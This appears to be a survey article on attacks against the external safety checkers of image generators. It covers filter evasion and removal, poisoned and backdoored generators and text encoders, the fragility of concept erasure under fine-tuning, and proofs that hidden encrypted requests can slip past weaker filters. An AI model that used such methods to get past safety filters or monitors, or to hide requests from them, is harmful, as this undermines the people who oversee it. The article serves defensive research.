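# Attacks on the external safety modules of image generators

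## What external safety modules are and where they sit

An image generator is a model that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer one to the public seldom rely on the generator alone to refuse harmful requests. They add external safety modules, which are separate models that assess prompts or images and can block them. A *prompt checker* assesses the prompt before the generator makes anything, and an *image checker* assesses the finished picture before the user sees it.

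Because the checker is separate, a company can retrain or replace it without changing an expensive generator, and can use one checker with several generators. But a separate checker also has its own training data, files and blind spots, and an attacker may not need to understand the generator to defeat it.

### One request through a hosted service

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, has enough detail to follow a single request from start to finish. (It is not the newest such document; OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a card for version 2.6.)

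A large language model checks the user's request, which may include a photograph to edit, against OpenAI's policy before the request reaches the generator. Requests that violate the policy are refused. In the April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI had said that "safety classifiers" did this check. It is hard to tell whether the system changed or only the wording.

A request that passes the first model goes to the image system, where a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks it. This model reads text and images together, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the intent of a prompt and the content of the policy. If the prompt or any uploaded picture violates the policy, the system doesn't generate an image. Otherwise the generator makes one, and the user receives it only if it passes a check by the same safety model. Because one model checks both the prompt and the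 finished image, a blind spot in it could weaken both checks.

OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the generator GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in a harmful picture that the user would have seen. For sexual content, 10.4% ended in a harmless picture and 89.1% in a block; for hate, the shares were 87.7% and 11.9%. This suggests that the checkers provide nearly all the protection against sexual content, while for hate the generator mostly produces acceptable pictures on its own. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors. Because every prompt was an attempt at misuse, the figures don't measure how often the checkers block harmless requests.

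Safety modules are not always this clearly separate from the generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the GPT-4o model itself. The first defence the addendum lists is refusal by the chat model, which looks more like part of the generator's own behaviour than an external check. The other two layers, which block prompts and finished images respectively, fit the definition better.

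### The same detectors in other jobs

Developers also run detectors over their training data, because a generator trained on little pornography should have more trouble drawing it. OpenAI uses safety classifiers this way for Images 2.5, and Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* lists classifiers, moderation by language models, and hash matching. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. It cannot recognise a new picture, so OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, over the files that users upload. A newer OpenAI classifier for the same material gives each image a risk score that helps human reviewers decide what to look at first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

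*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the data provider LAION also ran two image checkers over its open collections of web images to flag unsafe ones. One of these collections, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs.

Steering works inside the generator while the image is forming. The method in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) pushes the image away from a safety concept described in text. The paper found that steering the original Stable Diffusion reduced inappropriate images more than filtering the training data did for Stable Diffusion 2, and that combining the two worked best. Steering does not block images, so it does not count as an external safety module, but it can run alongside one. For example, the software in Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* returns both the image checker's flag and the concept used to steer the image.

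Researchers also use detectors to grade safety methods such as steering, so a detector's mistakes can pass unnoticed into the literature. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered generation by acting on sparse features of the generator's internal activity. They counted an image as unsafe if either of two public checkers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. On FLUX.1 Dev, the share of flagged images fell from 24.74% to 11.51%. But when Qu and colleagues tested the same pair of checkers on images that people had labelled, the pair reached an F1 score of only 0.665, where F1 balances missed harmful images against false alarms and 1 is perfect. A steering method would look safer than it is if its harmful images happened to confuse both checkers.

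### Embeddings, thresholds and the Stable Diffusion filter

Most of these checkers work from an *embedding* rather than directly from pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, so that similar meanings lie close together. The model that computes it is called an *encoder*. OpenAI's CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption land near each other in a shared space. In the version relevant here, each embedding has 768 numbers.

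Closeness usually means *cosine similarity*. One multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A checker's output must be yes or no, so someone has to choose a *threshold* above which the output changes.

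The image checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 examines the finished picture and does not use the prompt. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the procedure from the checker's public code. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding. The filter then computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and a set of stored embeddings, which the developers made by running short forbidden phrases through CLIP's text encoder. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for its phrase, the user gets a black image.

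Papers disagree about how many phrases there are. Rando and colleagues count 17, Qu and colleagues 20. The copy of the code that Hugging Face (2023) distributes explains the difference, because it holds two lists, one of 17 embeddings and one of 3. Only a match with one of the 17 can block a picture. The other 3, which Rando and colleagues call "special care concepts", stand for depictions of children, and a match with any of them lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. So 20 is right as a count of stored concepts, but Qu and colleagues go wrong when they write that closeness to any of the 20 leads to a block. (Rando and colleagues have a slip of their own: the pseudocode in their appendix applies the adjustment the wrong way round. Their main text agrees with the code.)

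A toy example with invented values makes the two lists easier to tell apart. Its embeddings have two numbers instead of 768. The filter stores one blocking concept at (1, 0), with a threshold of 0.605, and one special care concept at (0, 1), with a threshold of 0.75.

| Picture's embedding | Similarity to blocking concept | Similarity to special care concept | Blocking threshold in force | Result |
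|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.605 | black image |
| (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.595 | black image |
| (0, 5) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.595 | user sees it |

Each picture's embedding has length 5, so for the top row the similarity to the blocking concept is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 0.80, well over the threshold. The picture at (3, 4) scores 0.60, just under the usual threshold of 0.605, but it is blocked because its match with the special care concept lowers the threshold to 0.595. The picture at (0, 5) matches the special care concept perfectly but still passes, because a match with that concept alone does not block a picture.

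The actual blocking thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22. They are low on a scale that ends at 1 because a picture and a phrase rarely score near 1 in CLIP's space, even when they belong together. The stored phrases determine what the filter can catch, and the developers released them only as numbers. Rando and colleagues worked out the words and found that all 17 phrases concern nudity or sex. A violent picture can therefore pass without any attack, because none of the phrases covers violence.

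### Other designs

The Stable Diffusion filter involves hardly any learning beyond CLIP's own training. Qu and colleagues compare it with other checkers and list no training method or training data for it. The alternatives differ mainly in how much they learn from labelled pictures and whether they use CLIP.

Q16 also compares images with text, but it replaces hand-picked phrases with learned ones. Training started with the embeddings of two ordinary sentences, one calling the image positive and one calling it negative, and adjusted them on a database of 2,941 images with moral ratings. The adjusted embeddings, or "soft prompts", need not correspond to readable words. Q16 gives a new image the label of the closer soft prompt, so it needs no fixed threshold. Its morally negative category covers harm, inequality and degradation but not sexual content, so researchers often pair it with a nudity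 detector.

LAION's detector feeds only CLIP's image embedding into a small neural network, which LAION trained on part of its own data to recognise sexual images. Checkers of this kind are easy to build because CLIP already extracts most of the visual information they need. Another checker in the UnsafeBench comparison, which has separate outputs for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, needed only 800 labelled images for training.

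NudeNet does not use CLIP. Its developers trained an Xception image-recognition network from scratch on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. It checks only for sexually explicit content.

Vision-language models take an image and a text together and answer in text, so one can show them a picture and ask whether it is safe. They cover far more kinds of harm than the older checkers do, but their prose answers must be turned into decisions. Qu and colleagues trained a second model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and they counted a refusal to answer as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4V had an F1 score of 0.61 when they simply asked for a label, and 0.68 and 0.71 with two longer prompts that defined unsafe. They ended up asking three times and taking a majority vote. At the time, GPT-4V needed about $20 and 50 minutes to check a thousand images, which explains why so many researchers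 stayed with the small checkers.

Newer safety models take the written rules as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which infer the boundary between allowed and prohibited content from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify messages and chats, read the policy alongside the content each time, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. The monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5 seems to use a similar approach.

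Safety checkers are less varied than they look because many rely on CLIP. Of the five older checkers that Qu and colleagues compare, all but NudeNet do. LLaVA, one of the vision-language models they compare, also uses CLIP's image encoder. An attacker who finds or plants a flaw in such an encoder may therefore be able to exploit it against several otherwise unrelated checkers.

### Two kinds of error, and the attacks that cause them

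A checker can produce a *false negative*, where it passes harmful content, or a *false positive*, where it blocks harmless content. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed 30.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and flagged 42.5%. Which checker is better depends on which error does more harm.

Changing a filter's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. According to a comment in the Stable Diffusion filter's code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but blocks more benign images. Adding a layer can have the same effect. When OpenAI added chat refusals to the blocking layers of its 2025 system, the score for avoiding unsafe output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, while the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856. Even a low error rate can affect many images on services this large.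 OpenAI claims that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, The Next Web reports, though nobody has audited that figure. If a checker wrongly blocked one harmless image in a thousand at that volume, it would block about 3 million a week.

False positives can also depend on who is pictured. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz. This happened because CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden phrases, not because of an attack.

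The obvious aim of an attack is to get a forbidden picture past the checker, but an attacker could equally want the checker to block harmless pictures, either to make a rival's product useless or to suppress a subject.

In *evasion*, the most direct attack, the attacker changes the input so that an intact checker misjudges it. *Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts training data so that the finished model misjudges certain inputs. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one through poisoned data or through access to the model's files. A backdoored checker may do well on ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger.

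Three more kinds of attack target the checker as a piece of software. *Replacement* swaps all or part of the module for something else. Rando and colleagues worry about a version of this. Because the Stable Diffusion filter stores its concepts as unreadable numbers, somebody could repurpose it for censorship without readers of the code easily noticing. *Removal* deletes the checker or switches it off, which is a serious risk for open releases because the person running the generator also controls the checker. Stable Diffusion's filter was added to the code only three days before the public release, so the generator had already been running without it. When no check takes place, Hugging Face's software returns a missing value instead of yes or no, and an application that reads a missing value as "no" would treat an unchecked image as one that had passed. *Copying* means obtaining the checker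 or building an imitation of it. The original keeps working, but the attacker can study the copy in private or put it to another use.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines *white-box* access as full knowledge of a model, including its architecture and parameters, and *black-box* access as knowledge of its outputs alone. The paper applies these terms to generators, but they also work for checkers. (Its term "external safeguards" is narrower than "external safety modules" because it covers only prompt checks.) With *grey-box* access, the attacker knows part of the module. This is common with checkers built on CLIP, because anyone can download CLIP even if a company keeps the small network on top of it private.

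By these definitions, the Stable Diffusion filter is open to white-box attack because its encoder, stored embeddings and thresholds are all public, although its developers hid the words behind the concepts. The checkers around ChatGPT Images are a black box to users, who may not even know which layer stopped a picture.

Limited access to a model also restricts what researchers can test. Qu and colleagues used altered images to try to fool the checkers they were testing. Their method needs *gradients*, which show how each small change to an input would change a model's answer. OpenAI does not provide gradients for GPT-4V, so the researchers left it out of that test, and the results don't show whether it would have resisted the attack.

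## How attacking a checker differs from attacking the generator

An attack on a checker and an attack on the generator can both result in the same forbidden picture reaching a user, but they do different damage and need different repairs.

An attacker who alters a picture slightly so that an image checker passes it changes neither the generator nor the checker, which will still block the unaltered picture. Repairing the checker protects every generator that relies on it. Tampering with the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, changes the model's file, so every copy of that file contains the change. A better checker can hide this damage but not repair it.

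Fooling or removing a checker also lets through only what the generator could already draw, so the attacker gains little if the generator never learned the forbidden subject. Poisoning a generator, by contrast, can add new behaviors.

The choice of target doesn't determine whether an attack changes the model itself. Poisoning a checker does lasting damage to it, and *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) points out that an attacker can manipulate an intact generator through its inputs alone.

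| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed | What remains afterwards | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a checker | the prompt or picture | sometimes only the checker's answers | both models, unchanged | retrain or replace the checker |
| Removing a checker | the software around the generator | control of that software | a generator with no check | restore the checker, if the operator wants it |
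| Manipulating a generator through its prompt | the prompt | sometimes only the generator's pictures | both models, unchanged | retrain the generator or block such prompts |
| Poisoning a generator | the generator's weights | its training data or files | a harmful generator, in every copy | find a clean version or retrain |

### A worked example

Which layer is most worth attacking depends on how well each one works. The numbers here are invented. A harmful prompt passes the prompt checker with probability 0.5. If it passes, the generator makes the harmful picture with probability 0.4, and otherwise makes something harmless. If it makes the harmful picture, the image checker passes it with probability 0.1. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the chance that the user receives the picture is

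0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

Removing the image checker replaces 0.1 with 1 and raises the result to 0.2, while doubling the generator's compliance from 0.4 to 0.8 raises it only to 0.04. Removing the checker has the larger effect only when the checker is good, as it is in the top row of this table.

| Image checker passes the harmful picture | Nothing attacked | Image checker removed | Generator's compliance doubled |
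|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Removing the checker always gives 0.20, however good the checker was. Doubling the generator's compliance always doubles the starting figure. The two attacks are equally useful when the checker passes half of the harmful pictures. If it passes more, attacking the generator is more useful.

The order can also reverse when the generator rarely makes the harmful picture. If it does so with probability 0.02 and the other numbers stay as they were at first, the attack succeeds with probability 0.001 before any layer is defeated. Removing the image checker raises this to 0.01, while making the generator produce the picture every time raises it to 0.05. An attacker who can completely defeat any one layer gains the most by defeating the one the attack is least likely to get past.

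*Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements that can replace some of the invented values. It tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, a collection of about 4,700 user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. For the sexual prompts, 23% of the results were unsafe without a filter and 8% with Stable Diffusion's own filter, so removing the filter would nearly triple the rate. For violent prompts the rates were 32% and 28%, so removing the filter would multiply the rate by only 1.14, because none of the filter's phrases covers violence. An attacker seeking violent images would therefore gain far more by doubling the generator's compliance than by removing the filter. The scores came from Q16 and NudeNet, whose errors make the exact ratios doubtful, but the gap between the two categories is large.

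Multiplying the layers' probabilities gives the wrong answer if an attack on one layer also affects another. Disguising a prompt to raise the 0.5 chance of passing the prompt checker may also make the request harder for the generator to understand, which lowers the 0.4 chance that it produces the requested image. Users can also try again. If attempts were independent, a 2% chance of success per attempt would become about a 64% chance of at least one success over 50 attempts.

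### Harm from innocent prompts

So far the user has wanted the harmful picture. With a poisoned generator, nobody at the keyboard needs to want it.

In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 (trained the finished model a little further) on variants of a hateful meme, each with an innocent caption about a cat or a dog. Ordinary requests for that animal then produced pictures resembling the meme. Twenty training pictures were enough for all four memes tested, and five were enough for some.

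The attacker needs full control of the fine-tuning, which users of a hosted service don't have. Wu and colleagues instead consider an attacker who supplies the model. A company might download a poisoned generator from a public platform, or hire a dishonest contractor who trains one, and then unknowingly offer it to customers.

The poison spread further than the researchers intended. After training on cats, the generator also drew the meme when they asked for a dog, an aeroplane or a truck. The effect was stronger for subjects that the original generator drew more like cats. This spread makes a crude attack easier to notice. The generator's FID score, which measures how much its pictures differ from real photographs, rose from 40.4 to 91.9 for one meme. But a variant of the attack designed to limit the spread brought the score down to 49.4, so a company that tests only general picture quality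 could miss that variant.

A prompt checker can't help here because the prompt is harmless. Only the image checker could block the picture, and image checkers have trouble with hateful memes. Stable Diffusion's filter accepts Pepe the Frog, one of the four memes. Wu and colleagues also cite a classifier that is over 90% accurate on several broad kinds of unsafe picture but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. Suppose this classifier misses the other 56% or so, and a poisoned generator draws the meme in 80% of the pictures for its chosen prompt (an invented figure). The user would then receive the meme with probability 1 × 0.8 × 0.56, or about 0.45, without having asked for anything harmful.

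A better checker could reduce that number, but the generator would still be poisoned, and the company can't repair it until it suspects a problem. *BlackMirror* (2026) describes one way to look for poisoning from outside the model, by testing whether the pictures deviate from their prompts.

### Erasing a concept from the generator

If checkers are easy to remove, a developer might try to make the generator unable to draw the forbidden subject. The obvious way is to train it on filtered data, but this takes a lot of compute and doesn't fully remove the subject. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images. In the paper's test on the I2P prompts, the model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

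Their alternative, *concept erasure*, changes the weights of a finished generator. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. To do so it predicts the noise in the unfinished picture, and the prompt affects that prediction. Write ε(x) for the original model's prediction without a prompt, where x is the unfinished picture, and ε(x, c) for its prediction when the prompt names the concept c. The difference between the two shows which way the concept pulls the picture. Gandikota and colleagues train a copy of the model so that, when the prompt names c, it predicts

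ε(x) − η [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η sets the strength of the erasure. As a toy case, let each prediction be a single number, with ε(x) = 2, ε(x, c) = 5 and η = 1. Naming the concept used to move the prediction up by 3, from 2 to 5. In the trained copy it moves the prediction down by 3, to −1. The method, known as ESD, needs no new pictures, since the original model supplies the training signal.

The effect of removing a concept from a generator depends on which weights change. The prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers. Changing only those layers removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly leaves other artists' styles intact. Changing the other weights removes a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which works better for removing nudity, but it also removed traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. Many later methods change the cross-attention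 layers. *HOSE* (2026), for example, alters their weights so that a harmful concept leads to a safe substitute, and limits the direction of the change to protect everything else.

Papers on concept erasure regularly begin with the weakness of external modules. Gandikota and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion's filter is "easy to disable" because the code and weights are public. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) makes the same point, and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that a filter does not change the generator's internal knowledge. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hosted services, where users can only send prompts, from released models, where users can remove external modules from their local copies.

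The argument is sound as far as it goes, because an erased generator has no separate part to leave out. Gandikota and colleagues go further, however. Their abstract claims that users cannot circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. (Their introduction is more careful and says "cannot be easily circumvented".)

### Changed weights can change again

Anyone who has the weights can train them further, which can bring back an erased concept even unintentionally. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the resulting models on other material. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of different celebrities. In another they erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, and tested the generator on prompts that usually produce such pictures. The table shows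 results for four of the seven methods. The celebrity columns show how often a detector recognised the erased person, and the unsafe columns show how often Q16 flagged the picture.

| Erasure method | Celebrity, before fine-tuning | Celebrity, after | Unsafe, before fine-tuning | Unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
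| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

UCE, which computes its change to the cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, looks almost immune to the fine-tuning. This is a real success for celebrities but means less for unsafe content, because 64.9% of the pictures were already unsafe before the fine-tuning and there was little erasure left to lose. In tests with everyday objects, generators that had used any of four methods, including UCE, sometimes drew an erased object after fine-tuning when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

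Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear model of the process, in which the concept always returns to some degree if the new training pushes the weights even partly in a direction that the erasure had suppressed. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) tried to use this geometry for defence in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They give an already erased model a short extra round of training and remove from each update the directions that matter most for visually similar concepts. Ordinary fine-tuning brought back Van Gogh's style after ESD had erased it. The extra round prevented this, but only narrowly, since the classifier's accuracy peaked at 28.6% and the researchers count 30% as a return. For golf balls, the extra round only delayed the return from the second of ten checkpoints to the fifth. The experiment didn't cover nudity or violence,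 so neither result can be assumed to carry over to them.

Deliberate attempts to restore erased concepts also succeed. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning can do this, and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) concludes from a different kind of test that many earlier methods had not truly erased the concepts. Xiahou and colleagues define the provider's responsibility for a released model as ending when somebody modifies the weights.

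The remaining argument for erasure is that it takes more effort to undo. Deleting a filter takes a small edit to the software, while undoing an erasure takes training pictures, computing time and some skill. This difference mostly disappears on a hosted service, where users can reach neither the filter nor the weights. The choice there depends on which method blocks more harm and spoils fewer harmless pictures.

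Meng and colleagues argue that removing harmful concepts from a generator also damages harmless ones, because the two share internal features. They call this damage the safety tax. Their measurements don't consistently favour either filtering or changing the generator. On I2P as a whole, Stable Diffusion's filter left 21% of results unsafe and ESD, which changes the generator, left 20%. On two sets of prompts about nudity, the filter removed 67% of it and ESD removed 93%. Their proposal, SafePatch, left 7% unsafe on I2P. They describe it as external because a separate network adds corrections while the generator's weights stay fixed. But it blocks nothing, so it is a kind of steering. Anyone who has the files can also remove it as easily as a filter, but their threat model excludes this case by assuming that attackers can only send prompts.

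### One text encoder, two jobs

The line between checker and generator is least clear at the text encoder, because both can use the same one. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into the embedding that guides image generation. A prompt checker can use that encoder to measure how close a prompt is to a forbidden concept.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in this encoder without changing the rest of the generator. They made two copies of the encoder, kept one fixed as a reference, and trained the other to match the reference's embeddings on ordinary prompts. When a prompt contained the trigger, the trained copy instead had to produce the embedding that the reference gives to a different prompt, chosen by the attacker. The trigger could be a single character that a reader would overlook.

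Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes. An encoder with 32 backdoors still responded to the triggers and, when paired with CLIP's image encoder, classified ordinary pictures almost as well as before. In some cases the trigger did not fully override the original prompt. The attacker needs the public encoder and a collection of ordinary text, but no knowledge of the victim's system. The hard part is getting the victim to install the altered file. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends the idea to the newer generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1 by altering the encoders' program code instead of their weights. A company that compares only the weights with a trusted copy would presumably miss the change.

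Struppek and colleagues also used the encoder with 32 backdoors, unchanged, in a search engine for the LAION-5B collection. When a query contained a trigger, the search returned pictures close to the attacker's hidden prompt. So the backdoor also works outside the generator, in a system that compares embeddings much as many checkers do. They didn't test it in a safety checker, and its effect there isn't obvious.

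Suppose a trigger makes an innocent-looking prompt produce the embedding of a violent one. A prompt checker that uses the same embedding should find it close to violence and block the request, while a checker with a clean encoder of its own would find only innocent words and pass it. Sharing the encoder helps the defender in this case. In the opposite case, a trigger gives a violent prompt a harmless embedding. The shared checker passes it, but the generator receives the same harmless embedding and has no instruction to draw violence. The attacker does better if only the checker's encoder is corrupt, or if the checker and the generator use different parts of the encoder's output. Stable Diffusion's own filter would behave as before in all of these cases, because it never runs the text encoder. (Poisoned CLIP models used for classification are a more direct threat to checkers of that kind.)

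The same technique can work as a safeguard. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and trained the encoder to ignore them. This suppressed explicit pictures for those words, but an indirect request, such as one for someone taking a shower, could still produce nudity.

In *Buster*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to close that gap by using the prompt's meaning as the trigger. They trained the encoder to give harmful prompts the embedding of a request for a cute cat, while keeping the embeddings of harmless prompts roughly the same. The training data included pairs with similar words and opposite meanings, so that a request for a sign forbidding nudity would still produce a sign. On I2P's sexual prompts, Buster removed 92.1% of the pictures that NudeNet had flagged in the unprotected model, compared with 88.6% for ESD and 78.9% for Stable Diffusion's filter.

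Those test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. On a separate set, removal ranged from 97.0% for harassment to 78.8% for illegal activity. The encoder also lost some general ability, with its accuracy at matching ordinary pictures to labels falling from 69.8% to between 59.8% and 65.9%, depending on the training set. Zhao and colleagues report removal rates above 92% against "adaptive" attacks, meaning attacks that take the defence into account. However, they ran four existing methods for getting past safeguards, none of which was designed to defeat Buster.

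Zhao and colleagues add that Buster could return a refusal instead of a cat. It would then act as a prompt checker inside the generator. It would be harder to delete than an ordinary filter because the generator needs a text encoder, but an attacker could replace it with a different encoder. Buster's threat model allows attackers to switch off external filters and assumes only that they lack the resources to train or fine-tune a model, neither of which is necessary to replace an encoder. Zhao and colleagues put OpenAI's public CLIP encoder into Stable Diffusion for their undefended baseline, and anyone with the files of a generator that contains Buster could do the same.

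## Mathematical results on filters and hidden backdoors

Zhao and colleagues tested Buster against four existing attacks, and most claims about checkers rest on tests of that kind. A proof can cover every filter or every attack of a given type, including ones that nobody has built yet, but it needs assumptions that real systems may not meet. Many of the proofs also show only that a bad case exists, not how common it is.

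### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider an untrusted language model behind a filter that reads each prompt and rejects the harmful ones. The people who build the filter can send prompts to the model but can't see its weights. The filter has to accept ordinary prompts, since otherwise it could simply reject everything, and it has to run much faster than the model. (If a company had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model, it could use that instead.)

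Their main theorem is that some models defeat every filter that runs much faster than they do. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. Take a number n that is the product of two secret primes, and a starting number r. The solution is the remainder on division by n after squaring r again and again, t times in all:

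s = r^(2^t) mod n

As far as cryptographers know, anyone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another. The setter can use the primes to shrink the exponent. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 1000, the solver does a thousand squarings. The setter knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so she can replace the exponent 2^1000 by its remainder on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 16, and 2^16 takes only four squarings. Both people get 31. (A real n is far too large to factor.)

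The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to the puzzle, which makes it look like a string of random bits. Language models use random bits to choose between likely next words, so the attacker can replace those bits with the encrypted request when generating an innocent-looking prompt. The specially built model in the proof recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt looks like any other.

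If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, a filter that can't break the encryption fails even if it has more computing power than the model. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them also fail if the hidden message survives the rewriting, as a good watermark survives editing.

Ball and colleagues' result on filters that read the model's output sounds stronger, because it holds even when the filter can run for longer than the model. But for this proof they choose the definition of harm as well as the model. They count an output as harmful when a puzzle hidden in it decodes to something harmful. They accept that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise.

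These results do not show that ordinary models read hidden requests. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may look contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it does not show how many models behave this way. Their conclusion that external filters cannot make a system safe also goes further than the theorem, which proves only that some models can defeat such filters.

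### What carries over to image generators

Prompts for image generators are also text, so the hiding step works unchanged. The model in the proof is a wrapper that decodes the prompt and passes the hidden request to an ordinary model, which need not produce text. In principle, a dishonest supplier could build an image service whose prompts no fast checker can screen. An ordinary diffusion generator has no obvious way to decode the prompt, since it turns the prompt into an embedding and then runs a fixed number of denoising steps. Systems with a language model in front of the generator, or built into it, are closer to the theorem's setting.

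Even then, the hidden request would produce a visible picture, which an image checker could still block. The output theorem is a much weaker threat to image checkers than its wording suggests. People can recognize nudity or gore, so a company can collect labelled examples and train a checker on them. The method of hiding messages in outputs also requires a model that generates its output token by token. Some image generators do this, but extending the theorem to diffusion models would require a different proof.

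*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers undecidable policies, for which no program can always work out whether an output is forbidden. It proves that a guard that never passes a forbidden output under such a policy must reject infinitely many permitted ones. This result doesn't apply to pictures of a fixed size, because there are only finitely many of them and an impractically long table could in principle list every correct verdict. The paper notes that its theorem concerns only the number of permitted outputs rejected and doesn't show that any of them were valuable.

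Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) study more practical limits in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that most safety training makes harmful outputs rarer but not impossible, and that a filter with a limited budget may not catch the rest. They put several kinds of filter around current language models and raised the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and every kind of filter.

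Making new pictures until one passes the checker doesn't filter out harmful pictures that the checker fails to recognise. Suppose 20% of a generator's pictures are harmful, and the checker recognises only half of those. If the system must show its last attempt even when it fails the check, the user sees a harmful picture 20% of the time with one attempt and 12% of the time with two. With unlimited attempts the rate is still about 11%, because 90% of the generator's pictures pass, including the 10% that are harmful but unrecognised.

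The measured floor is less certain than the arithmetic. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful outputs by keyword, so they might have counted a refusal that repeated a dangerous word as harmful. They didn't test image generators, and a plateau in the models they tested doesn't prove that every filter has one.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The filtering theorems assume that the filter is trustworthy and the model is not. An operator who downloads a filter, or pays someone to train one, has to worry that the filter itself may be untrustworthy.

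Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study classifiers with a backdoor that lets anyone holding a secret key change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. How much reassurance a tester can take from finding no backdoor therefore depends on what the tester was able to examine.

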